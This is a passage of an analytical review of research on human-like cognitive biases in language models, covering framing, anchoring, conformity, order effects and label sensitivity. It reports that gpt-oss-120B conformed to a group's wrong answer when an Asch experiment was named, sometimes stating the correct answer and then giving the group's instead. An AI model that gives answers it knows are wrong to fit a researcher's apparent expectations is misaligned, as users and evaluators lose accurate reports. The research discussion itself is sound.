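The table shows what we would expect under each of three explanations. The last row gives Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing sensitivity to framing | Large gap | Large gap | Large gap | Large gap |
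| Memorised answers to the disease problem | Large gap | Large gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Acting out a named experiment | Small gap | Large gap | Small gap | Large gap |
| **Frame gap measured by Bose** | **2 points** | **62 points** | **2 points** | **79 points** |

The results fit the idea that the model acts out an experiment when someone names it. The gap was larger for the invented problem than for the disease, which suggests that the model was not simply repeating the famous percentages. However, it could still have learned the general pattern that people in framing experiments avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Bose points out that the model might apply this pattern more freely to invented content, since no memorised answer would interfere.

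Another of Bose's experiments shows a model acting in this way more clearly. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity studies, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and they often went along with the group. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the experiment wasn't named, but when it was, the model conformed in 83% of trials with lines and 39% of trials with invented symbols. In some replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead.

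Memorisation of the textbook version produces a different pattern. When a prompt named the experiment and described Llama 3.3 70B as warm and cooperative, it conformed in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with invented symbols. Someone who had tested it only on lines might have concluded that it gives in to social pressure. The comparison is imperfect because the invented task may have been harder for some models than for others, but the drop is large.

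### How far the framing result goes

The 2-point gap without the name is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model took the sure option nearly every time under either wording in both unnamed conditions. A person who would accept the gamble only at much better odds would do the same, and we wouldn't conclude that wording has no influence on her. It would be a better test to change the numbers until the model chose each option equally often.

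One of Bose's other conditions comes close to this. When the prompt described the model as sceptical and independent-minded but didn't name the experiment, the model chose the sure option only about half of the time, so there was plenty of room for its choices to differ between wordings. The gap was 4 points for the disease problem and 14 points in the opposite direction for the invented one. A lack of room therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, though describing the model's character may also have changed how it responded to the wording.

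Bose's result also seems to conflict with Chandramouli and Gernand's. Their prompts never mentioned framing, yet all six of their models had large gaps. This may be partly because gpt-oss-120B was built to reason before answering, while the six models answered at once. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, conversational models were more sensitive to framing than people were, and reasoning models mostly weren't sensitive to it. Chandramouli and Gernand also told their models that they were participants in a decision-making study, which may have been enough of a hint. Running the same scenarios without that sentence would test this.

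Bose tested framing on only one model, with only one scenario in each condition. The difference between 62 and 79 points could therefore come from the details of the invented story rather than from the fact that it was invented. Naming the experiment might also act as an instruction, since a model told that it is in a framing study may infer that the researcher wants a framing effect.

Bose proposes to test this by giving the model the wrong name for the effect being studied. For example, the model would receive the disease problem but be told that the study is about anchoring. A model that follows the label should look for a number to anchor on, while one that recognises the problem should still produce the usual frame gap. Bose hasn't yet run this test, or a version with hints but no name.

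### Anchors on known and invented quantities

Bose's results for anchoring are quite different. The measure is an anchoring index, which for a typical question is:

(estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. For Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations, the index was (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. Bose takes 0.49 as typical of people.

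For general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had a median index of exactly 0, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. For invented commodities, which its training data could not have covered, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, and naming the experiment again made little difference. Naming the experiment did not trigger human-like answers here, and neither result matched the human pattern, which lies between the two extremes.

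A single sensible rule could produce both of the model's results. Suppose that a respondent treats the anchor as a clue and combines it with what she already knows. If the variance of her own estimate is K and the variance of the clue is C, the best weight to put on the anchor is:

K / (K + C)

The weight on the anchor is close to 0 when a person knows the answer, because K is close to 0, and close to 1 when they know nothing, because K is very large. With partial knowledge, the weight falls in between, as people's usually does. A model that follows this rule would be using evidence well, at least when the anchor is informative. In the classic experiment, the anchor came from a wheel of fortune, so the best weight was 0.

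Testing whether gpt-oss-120B follows such a rule would require questions it can partly answer, such as the populations of small towns. If the index rose smoothly as the model's knowledge became less certain, its anchoring would be predictable. If the index jumped from 0 to 1, the model would be either recalling a fact or copying a number, without adjusting partway as a person does. Bose's design could include such questions, but so far it covers only the two extremes.

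Bose also tested whether the model would persist with a failing project because of money already spent, as people often do. It never noticeably did, with or without the name. If the model were generally willing to act like a human subject, it would have shown this effect too, so its readiness to imitate people seems to depend on the experiment. A single score for how humanlike a model's biases are would not show this variation.

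### What reproduction implies under each view

On the stricter view, a humanlike frame gap is a failure because the answers changed when the facts did not. Bose's results also support the main reason for being strict, by showing that at least one model can produce a famous human result when a prompt names the experiment, with little sign of the effect otherwise. But this makes the gap poor evidence in either direction. If a model changed its answers only because it was imitating a human subject, the gap doesn't show that it lacks its own attitude to risk.

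On the same-standard view, a gap of ordinary human size is no reason to deny that a model has an attitude to risk. This would apply to Gemini 2.5 Flash without cards, where the gap was 27 points. But the gap isn't evidence that the model has such an attitude either. Psychologists treat results as unreliable when participants guess the purpose of an experiment and give the answers they think the researcher wants. If we treat models like people, we should also set aside the gaps of 62 and 79 points that appeared when Bose named the experiment, and judge the model by the conditions without the name.

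On the prediction view, a model's resemblance to people matters only as a source of predictions. An observer who assumed that GPT-3 thought like a person would have predicted its choices well when the sure option saved a third of the people, but might have been badly wrong when it saved three-quarters. An observer who had studied GPT-3 in both situations could have predicted both choices. For gpt-oss-120B, the most useful thing to know is whether the prompt names the experiment. Knowing this makes its answers fairly predictable, but the prediction depends on a label rather than on how the model weighs risks, so it doesn't support crediting the model with an attitude to risk.

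### What exaggeration implies under each view

A frame gap of 79 points is a clearer failure by the stricter standard than a gap of 27, and it matters more to anyone who relies on the model's advice. But it isn't proportionally stronger evidence that the model has no disposition, because when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, a small effect of wording can produce a large gap. A supporter of the stricter view could check this by measuring the probabilities directly, or by finding how far the numbers in the problem have to change before the model switches its choice.

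On the same-standard view, exaggerating a human framing effect is harder to excuse than reproducing it. A gap of 20 to 30 points is excusable because people show one that large, but five of Chandramouli and Gernand's six models exceeded that range. The models had no chance to reason, so before counting the excess against them, we would need to know how people behave when they have to answer at once. The preference for "no" in moral dilemmas is harder to excuse, because people who considered the same dilemmas didn't show it. On this view, that preference is a reason to doubt that a model's yes or no expresses a moral judgment.

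On the prediction view, a gap's consistency matters more than its size. GPT-4o-mini does badly by this standard because its gap varied so much between paraphrases that an observer who measured it with one set of sentences could not have predicted it well for another. A model with a larger but steadier gap would do better.

Chandramouli and Gernand's figures also allow a rough test of whether differences between models persist when the wording changes. Without cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o both chose the sure option every time under the gain wording, which leaves 14 pairs of models that differed. In 10 of these pairs, the model that chose the sure option more often under the gain wording also did so under the loss wording, compared with 7 expected by chance. This is slight evidence of stable differences in caution, because there are only six models and four of them chose the sure option at least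 97% of the time under the gain wording. Scenarios in which the sure option saves fewer people would spread out the models' choices and make the comparison more informative.

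## Models that lack human effects or react where people do not

Some models barely react to wording changes that sway most people, while others react to changes most people would hardly notice, such as a typo. Both results are easy to misread. A frame gap of zero can come from a settled preference or from a model giving the same answer regardless of the question. A reaction to typos can mean the model has no view, or only that it had trouble reading the question.

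### Choosing by averages

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. They used three pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 for A, 32.6 for B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 for A, 3,500 for B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B |

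Each pair had two versions, one with the amounts as winnings and one with them as losses. The options appeared in both orders, and the models answered every version 10 times at a temperature of 1.

The models divided into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly took the option with the better average, and the order of the options made almost no difference. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes that option. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, and order strongly influenced their choices. Neither group chose much like people, and even the closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices.

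Three pairs of gambles can't show how a model handles risk in general, but the models still divided into the same two groups when the instructions were reworded. Ge and colleagues were also surprised to find that people were more like reasoning models than conversational ones in their sensitivity to order and framing. The framing result depends on an unusual definition.

### Why people scored well on framing

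Ge and colleagues measure what they call frame consistency:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

For the second pair of gambles, p(gain) is the share of choices for the 80% chance when the amounts are winnings, and p(loss) is the share when they are losses. The score is 1 when the two shares add up to 100%, as they do if every choice reverses between gains and losses. The table applies the formula to four kinds of chooser. The last row uses figures from 1979, when Kahneman and Tversky offered people a similar choice between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000.

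| Chooser | Gambles with winnings | Gambles with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the average | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| People in 1979 | 20% | 92% | 0.88 |

Someone who chooses by averages should reverse her choice between winnings and losses, since a higher average is better for winnings and worse for losses. But people who are cautious with gains and bold with losses, as prospect theory predicts, also score close to 1. Someone who dislikes risk in every situation scores 0, although her attitude to risk doesn't change.

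Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, whereas "saved" and "die" in the disease problem describe the same one. So we can't conclude that the people in this study would have had a smaller frame gap than the conversational models on the disease problem.

The result on order is easier to interpret, because the facts stay the same when the options swap places. Choosing at random would also score well on this measure, but the reasoning models gave nearly the same answer every time. A model that always picks the first option would score 0 for both order and framing. Some of the conversational models' apparent sensitivity to framing could therefore come from a preference for one position.

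### A preference or a calculation

Reasoning models might ignore the order of the options because they have a stable attitude to risk, or because they treat the question as arithmetic. Comparisons between open models support the second explanation. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics chose much more like someone who goes by expected value than the version for general conversation did. Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is probably the main difference between the two groups.

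A habit of calculating averages is still a disposition, but it may apply only to some kinds of question. Asking about home insurance is a simple way to test this. A policy usually costs more than the average loss it covers, so an adviser who cared only about averages would tell most families not to insure their homes. A model that goes by averages in lotteries but recommends home insurance would have learned how to answer questions about lotteries without becoming neutral toward risk in general.

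Researchers could also test this with the disease problem. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the calculation doesn't favour either. If the sure option saved 190 people instead of 200, a model that goes by averages should take the gamble every time, under both the "saved" and "die" wordings. A cautious model should keep taking the sure option until the number falls further. This would help to explain why gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option in Bose's experiment when the prompt didn't name the effect. It may have been cautious, or it may just have tended to break ties that way.

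Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated chances with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but most of the smaller open reasoning models moved much further from choosing by averages. A preference for high averages shouldn't disappear because the averages are harder to see, but a model could have the preference and lack the skill to apply it to a long list. Short lists are also a poor guide to the true averages. In the first pair of gambles, the true averages differ by less than half a point, while the average of 20 payoffs is typically off by about 10 points.

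### When no gap can appear

A frame gap can also be missing because nearly all the answers already favor one option, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In the invented example below, wording always shifts the log odds of choosing the sure option by the same amount, enough to produce a 28-point gap in an evenly divided group.

| Share choosing the sure option without any effect of wording | Under "saved" | Under "die" | Frame gap |
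|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| 88% | 93% | 81% | 12 points |
| 98% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 2 points |
| 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 points |

The wording has as much influence in the last row as in the first. But for the last row, we would expect only about one gamble under "saved" and two under "die" in 500 runs of each version, and no researcher would notice the difference.

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated 14 psychology experiments on GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times. They could not analyse six of them as planned because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to an important question.

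One of the six was another framing problem by Tversky and Kahneman. A shopper wants a cheap item and an expensive one, and can save a fixed sum by going to a distant branch of the shop. In a large study of people, 49% would make the trip if the discount was on the cheap item and 32% if it was on the expensive one. GPT-3.5 chose to make the trip in all 1,040 runs. Its frame gap was zero, compared with 17 points for people, but we can infer almost nothing from this about whether the wording influenced the model.

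Even near-unanimous answers could depend on the order of the options. GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs when that option came last, but as strongly liberal in 99.3% of runs when Park and colleagues reversed the list. By contrast, it answered almost every time, in either order, that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. It also gave that answer in all 982 runs in which the prompt assigned it a random age, religion and education. Six of the nine near-unanimous answers that Park and colleagues checked survived the reversal.

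A researcher who finds no frame gap can check for a ceiling by adjusting the numbers, as suggested for Bose's experiment. If the developer makes the model's probabilities available, the researcher can instead compare the log odds of the answers rather than the percentages. In the table above, the difference in log odds is the same in every row.

### Consistent advice and good advice

Even a model that really lacks framing effects is not necessarily a better adviser. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove humanlike biases. They argue that many biases serve people well in some circumstances, and that removing one means choosing what will replace it. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one person instead. A bias towards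 inaction would keep it on course. Correcting the bias would not make the car neutral, because turning is also a moral choice.

Their article is a commentary and reports no experiment, but the second argument applies to the disease problem. A developer who wants a model to give the same answer under "saved" and "die" has to decide which answer that should be, and framing invariance doesn't favour either. The developer could choose the option with the better average outcome, but that isn't always wise. A family that needs 3,500 to keep its home has a good reason to take that sum for certain over an 80% chance of 5,000, even though the gamble is worth 4,000 on average. An adviser that recommended the gamble under every wording would be consistent but would give this family bad advice.

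The argument is less convincing for reactions that serve no purpose. Dentella and colleagues also apply their point about neutrality to biases found only in models, such as the preference for "no" in moral advice. Someone has to decide how readily a model should recommend action, but that doesn't justify letting its recommendation depend on whether the question asks about acting or refraining.

On the stricter view, GPT-3.5's unanimous answer about the shop should not count in its favour until someone shows that its answer changes to staying at home when the discount is small enough.

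On the same-standard view, a model's lack of a human effect is no reason to deny that it has a disposition. Up to half of the students in 1981 may have had the same preference under both wordings, and nobody would deny on that basis that they had dispositions. Lacking human effects does count against using a model as a stand-in for people in surveys, but that is a separate question from whether it has a disposition.

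Prospect theory predicts reasoning models' choices very well. Ge and colleagues fitted a version with four adjustable parameters to each model's choices. For gambles with stated chances, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was at least 0.96 for the leading reasoning models, compared with 0.79 for people and 0.55 to 0.87 for conversational models. But there were only three pairs of gambles to predict, so this is weak evidence that the models have an attitude to risk that would show up elsewhere.

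### Typos and scrambled words

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, looked for human effects and for reactions that people don't have. They tested nine models, including several versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on 2,578 pairs of questions based on American opinion surveys. Each pair had an original question and an altered one, and each model answered every question 50 times. Five of the alterations are known to influence people:

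- asking whether the respondent agrees with a statement, which makes people more likely to endorse it
- using "forbid" instead of "not allow"
- reversing the order of the options
- adding "don't know", which draws some people away from the middle option
- removing the middle option, which moves people to the mild answers on either side

The other three changes were neutral. One put a wrong letter in some words, another swapped two letters in each longer word, and the third kept the first and last letters of longer words but scrambled the rest.

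No model showed all five human effects, and every model reacted to some of the neutral changes. The tuning that turned Llama 2 into a chatbot seemed to make it less humanlike in both respects. Most of the human effects were weaker in the chatbots, especially those involving agreement and "forbid". But in 23 of the 29 comparisons where both the original model and the chatbot reacted to a neutral change, the chatbot reacted more strongly.

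This study is three years old, and none of its models had a separate reasoning phase. It relied on earlier research for its human results instead of giving people the same altered questions, so it can compare the direction of the effects in models and people but not their size.

The scrambled words are also harder for a model than they look, because a language model receives words or pieces of words as single units rather than seeing the letters as a person does. Scrambling "private" replaces a familiar unit with several unfamiliar ones, which may be more like blurring the text for a human reader. If so, the model could change its answer because it misread the question. Researchers could check this by asking the model to write out the question with correct spelling before answering.

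Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether models were more sensitive to changes when they were less certain. They measured uncertainty by the spread of a model's 50 answers to the original question. In seven of the nine models, this spread had no clear relationship with how much the answers moved after one of the five alterations that influence people, and in the other two the relationship was weak. They describe this as another difference from people, citing research in which confident respondents were less affected by changes to a question. But Krosnick and Schuman found that people with strong or certain opinions were mostly just as susceptible as others, so models may resemble people in this respect.

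The result is also odd because ceiling effects alone should make answers shift less when a model starts out nearly unanimous. A possible explanation is that the models sometimes switched from giving one answer almost every time to giving another almost every time, as GPT-3.5 did when it described its politics.

### Moral preferences under new labels

A model can read "(A)" as easily as "Case 1", so relabelling the options is a fairer test than scrambling words. Oh and Demberg used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose who survives. They compared each model's answers to the original prompt with its answers to 15 variants that changed the labels, the order or small details such as punctuation.

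| Model | Answers that changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)" | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

A model choosing at random would have changed half of its answers after relabelling, so the Llama 2 model did no better than chance. Some of the change in the other models may also be random, because the temperature was 0.6 and some answers would have changed even if the researchers had sent the same prompt twice.

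Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but their results for the largest model are more mixed. They also tested several sets of about 1,000 dilemmas in which those at risk differed in only one way. For each dilemma, they compared the answers to the original prompt, a variant, and the same variant with letters as labels. Three random answers would disagree 75% of the time. The largest model's answers disagreed 70% of the time when the choice was between men and women and 59% when it was between young and old, but only 22% for more lives or fewer and 16% for humans or pets.

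Llama 3.1 70B therefore seems to have had a fairly robust preference for saving humans over pets and almost none between men and women. Those preferences aren't unreasonable. A person who thinks sex shouldn't matter also has no basis for choosing between a man and a woman, so her answer might depend on something trivial. Because Oh and Demberg didn't test people, we don't know how often human answers to these dilemmas change.

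The three views mostly lead to the same verdict when a model reacts to a neutral change. The reaction is a failure under the stricter view, and also under the same-standard view if people ignore the change. Proponents of both views should treat the reaction as evidence about the preference being tested, not about the whole model. For example, a model that answers at random about men and women may still prefer saving five lives to saving one.

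Even on the prediction view, a model's answers can be very predictable without supporting the claim that it has moral preferences, because the model may be reacting to labels. In one of Oh and Demberg's variants, the prompt used letters as labels and told the model never to start its answer with "I". Llama 2 7B had mostly chosen "Case 1" before, but now it always chose "(B)", so it gave the opposite of its original answer 97% of the time. Anyone who knew this could predict its answers without reading the dilemmas.

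### Order effects in a different direction

Models sometimes react to the same change as people, but differently. In written surveys, people tend to favour options near the top of a list. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models, using ten kinds of alteration and 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all the models consistently favoured the last option instead. GPT-3.5 did the same when describing its politics.

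This difference is evidence that the effect doesn't come from imitation, since a model that had learned to answer like survey respondents should favour the first option. But it doesn't make the models less consistent than people, because a lean towards the bottom of a list is no worse than an equal lean towards the top. Anyone who holds models to the same standard as people should therefore compare the size of the two effects and ignore their direction, which is irrelevant to the stricter standard too. Direction does matter for predicting a model's answers, and someone who assumed that the model leans the same way as people would predict them wrongly.

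### A regularity in human order effects

The order of two separate questions can also affect the answers, and in people the effect follows a surprisingly exact pattern. In a September 1997 poll, Gallup asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was. It asked the other half about Gore first.

| Order | Clinton honest | Gore honest |
|---|---|---|
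| Clinton first | 50% | 60% |
| Gore first | 57% | 68% |

More people called each man honest when the question about Gore came first. But the share who called only one of them honest was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Asking about Gore first mainly increased the number who called both men honest and reduced the number who called neither honest.

The QQ equality says that this share should be the same in either order. For any two yes-or-no questions, A and B, let q be:

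q = P(the answers differ when A comes first) − P(the answers differ when B comes first)

The equality holds when q = 0. In 2014, Wang and colleagues reported that it held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. Probability theory does not require this, since different people answered the questions in each order.

QQ stands for "quantum question". The equality follows from a model of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes the state that determines the next answer. The model doesn't require quantum processes in the brain, and Kang shows that a much simpler rule also produces the equality. Suppose that 50% of people would say yes to question A if it came first, and 70% would say yes to question B if it came first. Suppose also that, on the second question, 20% of people repeat their first answer and the rest answer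 as if they had not seen the first question.

If A comes first, the share saying yes to B falls from 70% to 66% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70%). If B comes first, the share saying yes to A rises from 50% to 54%. In both orders, only the 80% who don't repeat their first answer can give two different answers, and half of them do (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7). So 40% of people give different answers in either order, and q is 0.

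Most people probably don't follow this rule. It also implies larger order effects when the two questions have very different shares of yes answers, and Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Still, the example shows that even when answers satisfy the equality, we can't tell from that which process produced them.

The equality also describes groups, so it gives some support to the idea that human order effects are regular enough to predict, but it doesn't show that any individual has a stable opinion of Clinton.

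### Why the test told us little about a model

Kang tested the equality on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions, including ten from historical surveys. The procedure had three steps:

1. Ask the first question and read off the probability of each answer.
2. Continue the conversation once as if the model had given the first answer and once as if it had given the other, and read off the probabilities for the second question in each.
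3. Combine these into the probability that the two answers differ, then repeat everything in the opposite order.

The model violated the equality for 13 of the 18 pairs, counting any q more than 2 percentage points from zero as a violation. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model was more than 99% certain of its answer at most of the points where Kang measured it, so the violations may not show that its order effects have a different form from people's.

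The test is uninformative when a model's answers are nearly certain. If a model always gives a particular pair of answers in each order, the probability that the two answers differ is either 0% or 100%, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1. This rules out the small differences that make the human pattern striking. A model that always says yes to both questions has a q of 0 whether or not its answers resemble human ones. If changing the order reverses just one of its answers, q becomes 1 or −1.

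In one pair that passed, the model said yes to both questions with a probability of 39% and no to both with a probability of 61% when one question came first. When the other came first, it always said no to both. The order had a large effect, but q was 0 because the model always gave both questions the same answer.

The answer labels also affected the results. Kang ran 13 of the pairs twice, swapping which answer was "A" and which was "B", and averaged the results. For one pair, q was −0.56 with the first labelling and 0.92 with the second, so the average of 0.18 matched neither result. Swapping the labels changed the verdict for four pairs. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent still produced near-certain answers for seven of the eight pairs tested this way.

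Suppose another model gave varied answers and ignored the labels, but still violated the equality. Its order effects would differ in form from people's, but that alone would not show that it had no opinions. Under the stricter view, the order effect itself would be the problem, whether or not it satisfied the equality. Under the same-standard view, the violation would matter little, because nobody uses the equality to decide whether people have opinions. Someone trying to predict the model's answers could not use the equality to relate the two orders, but might find another connection between them.

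An informative test would first need questions that leave the model undecided. Kang also suggests combining several models or assigned characters, which would be more like the mix of people in a survey. Researchers should then report the results for each model or character separately, because a positive q in one and a negative q in another could average to zero and make the group look human.
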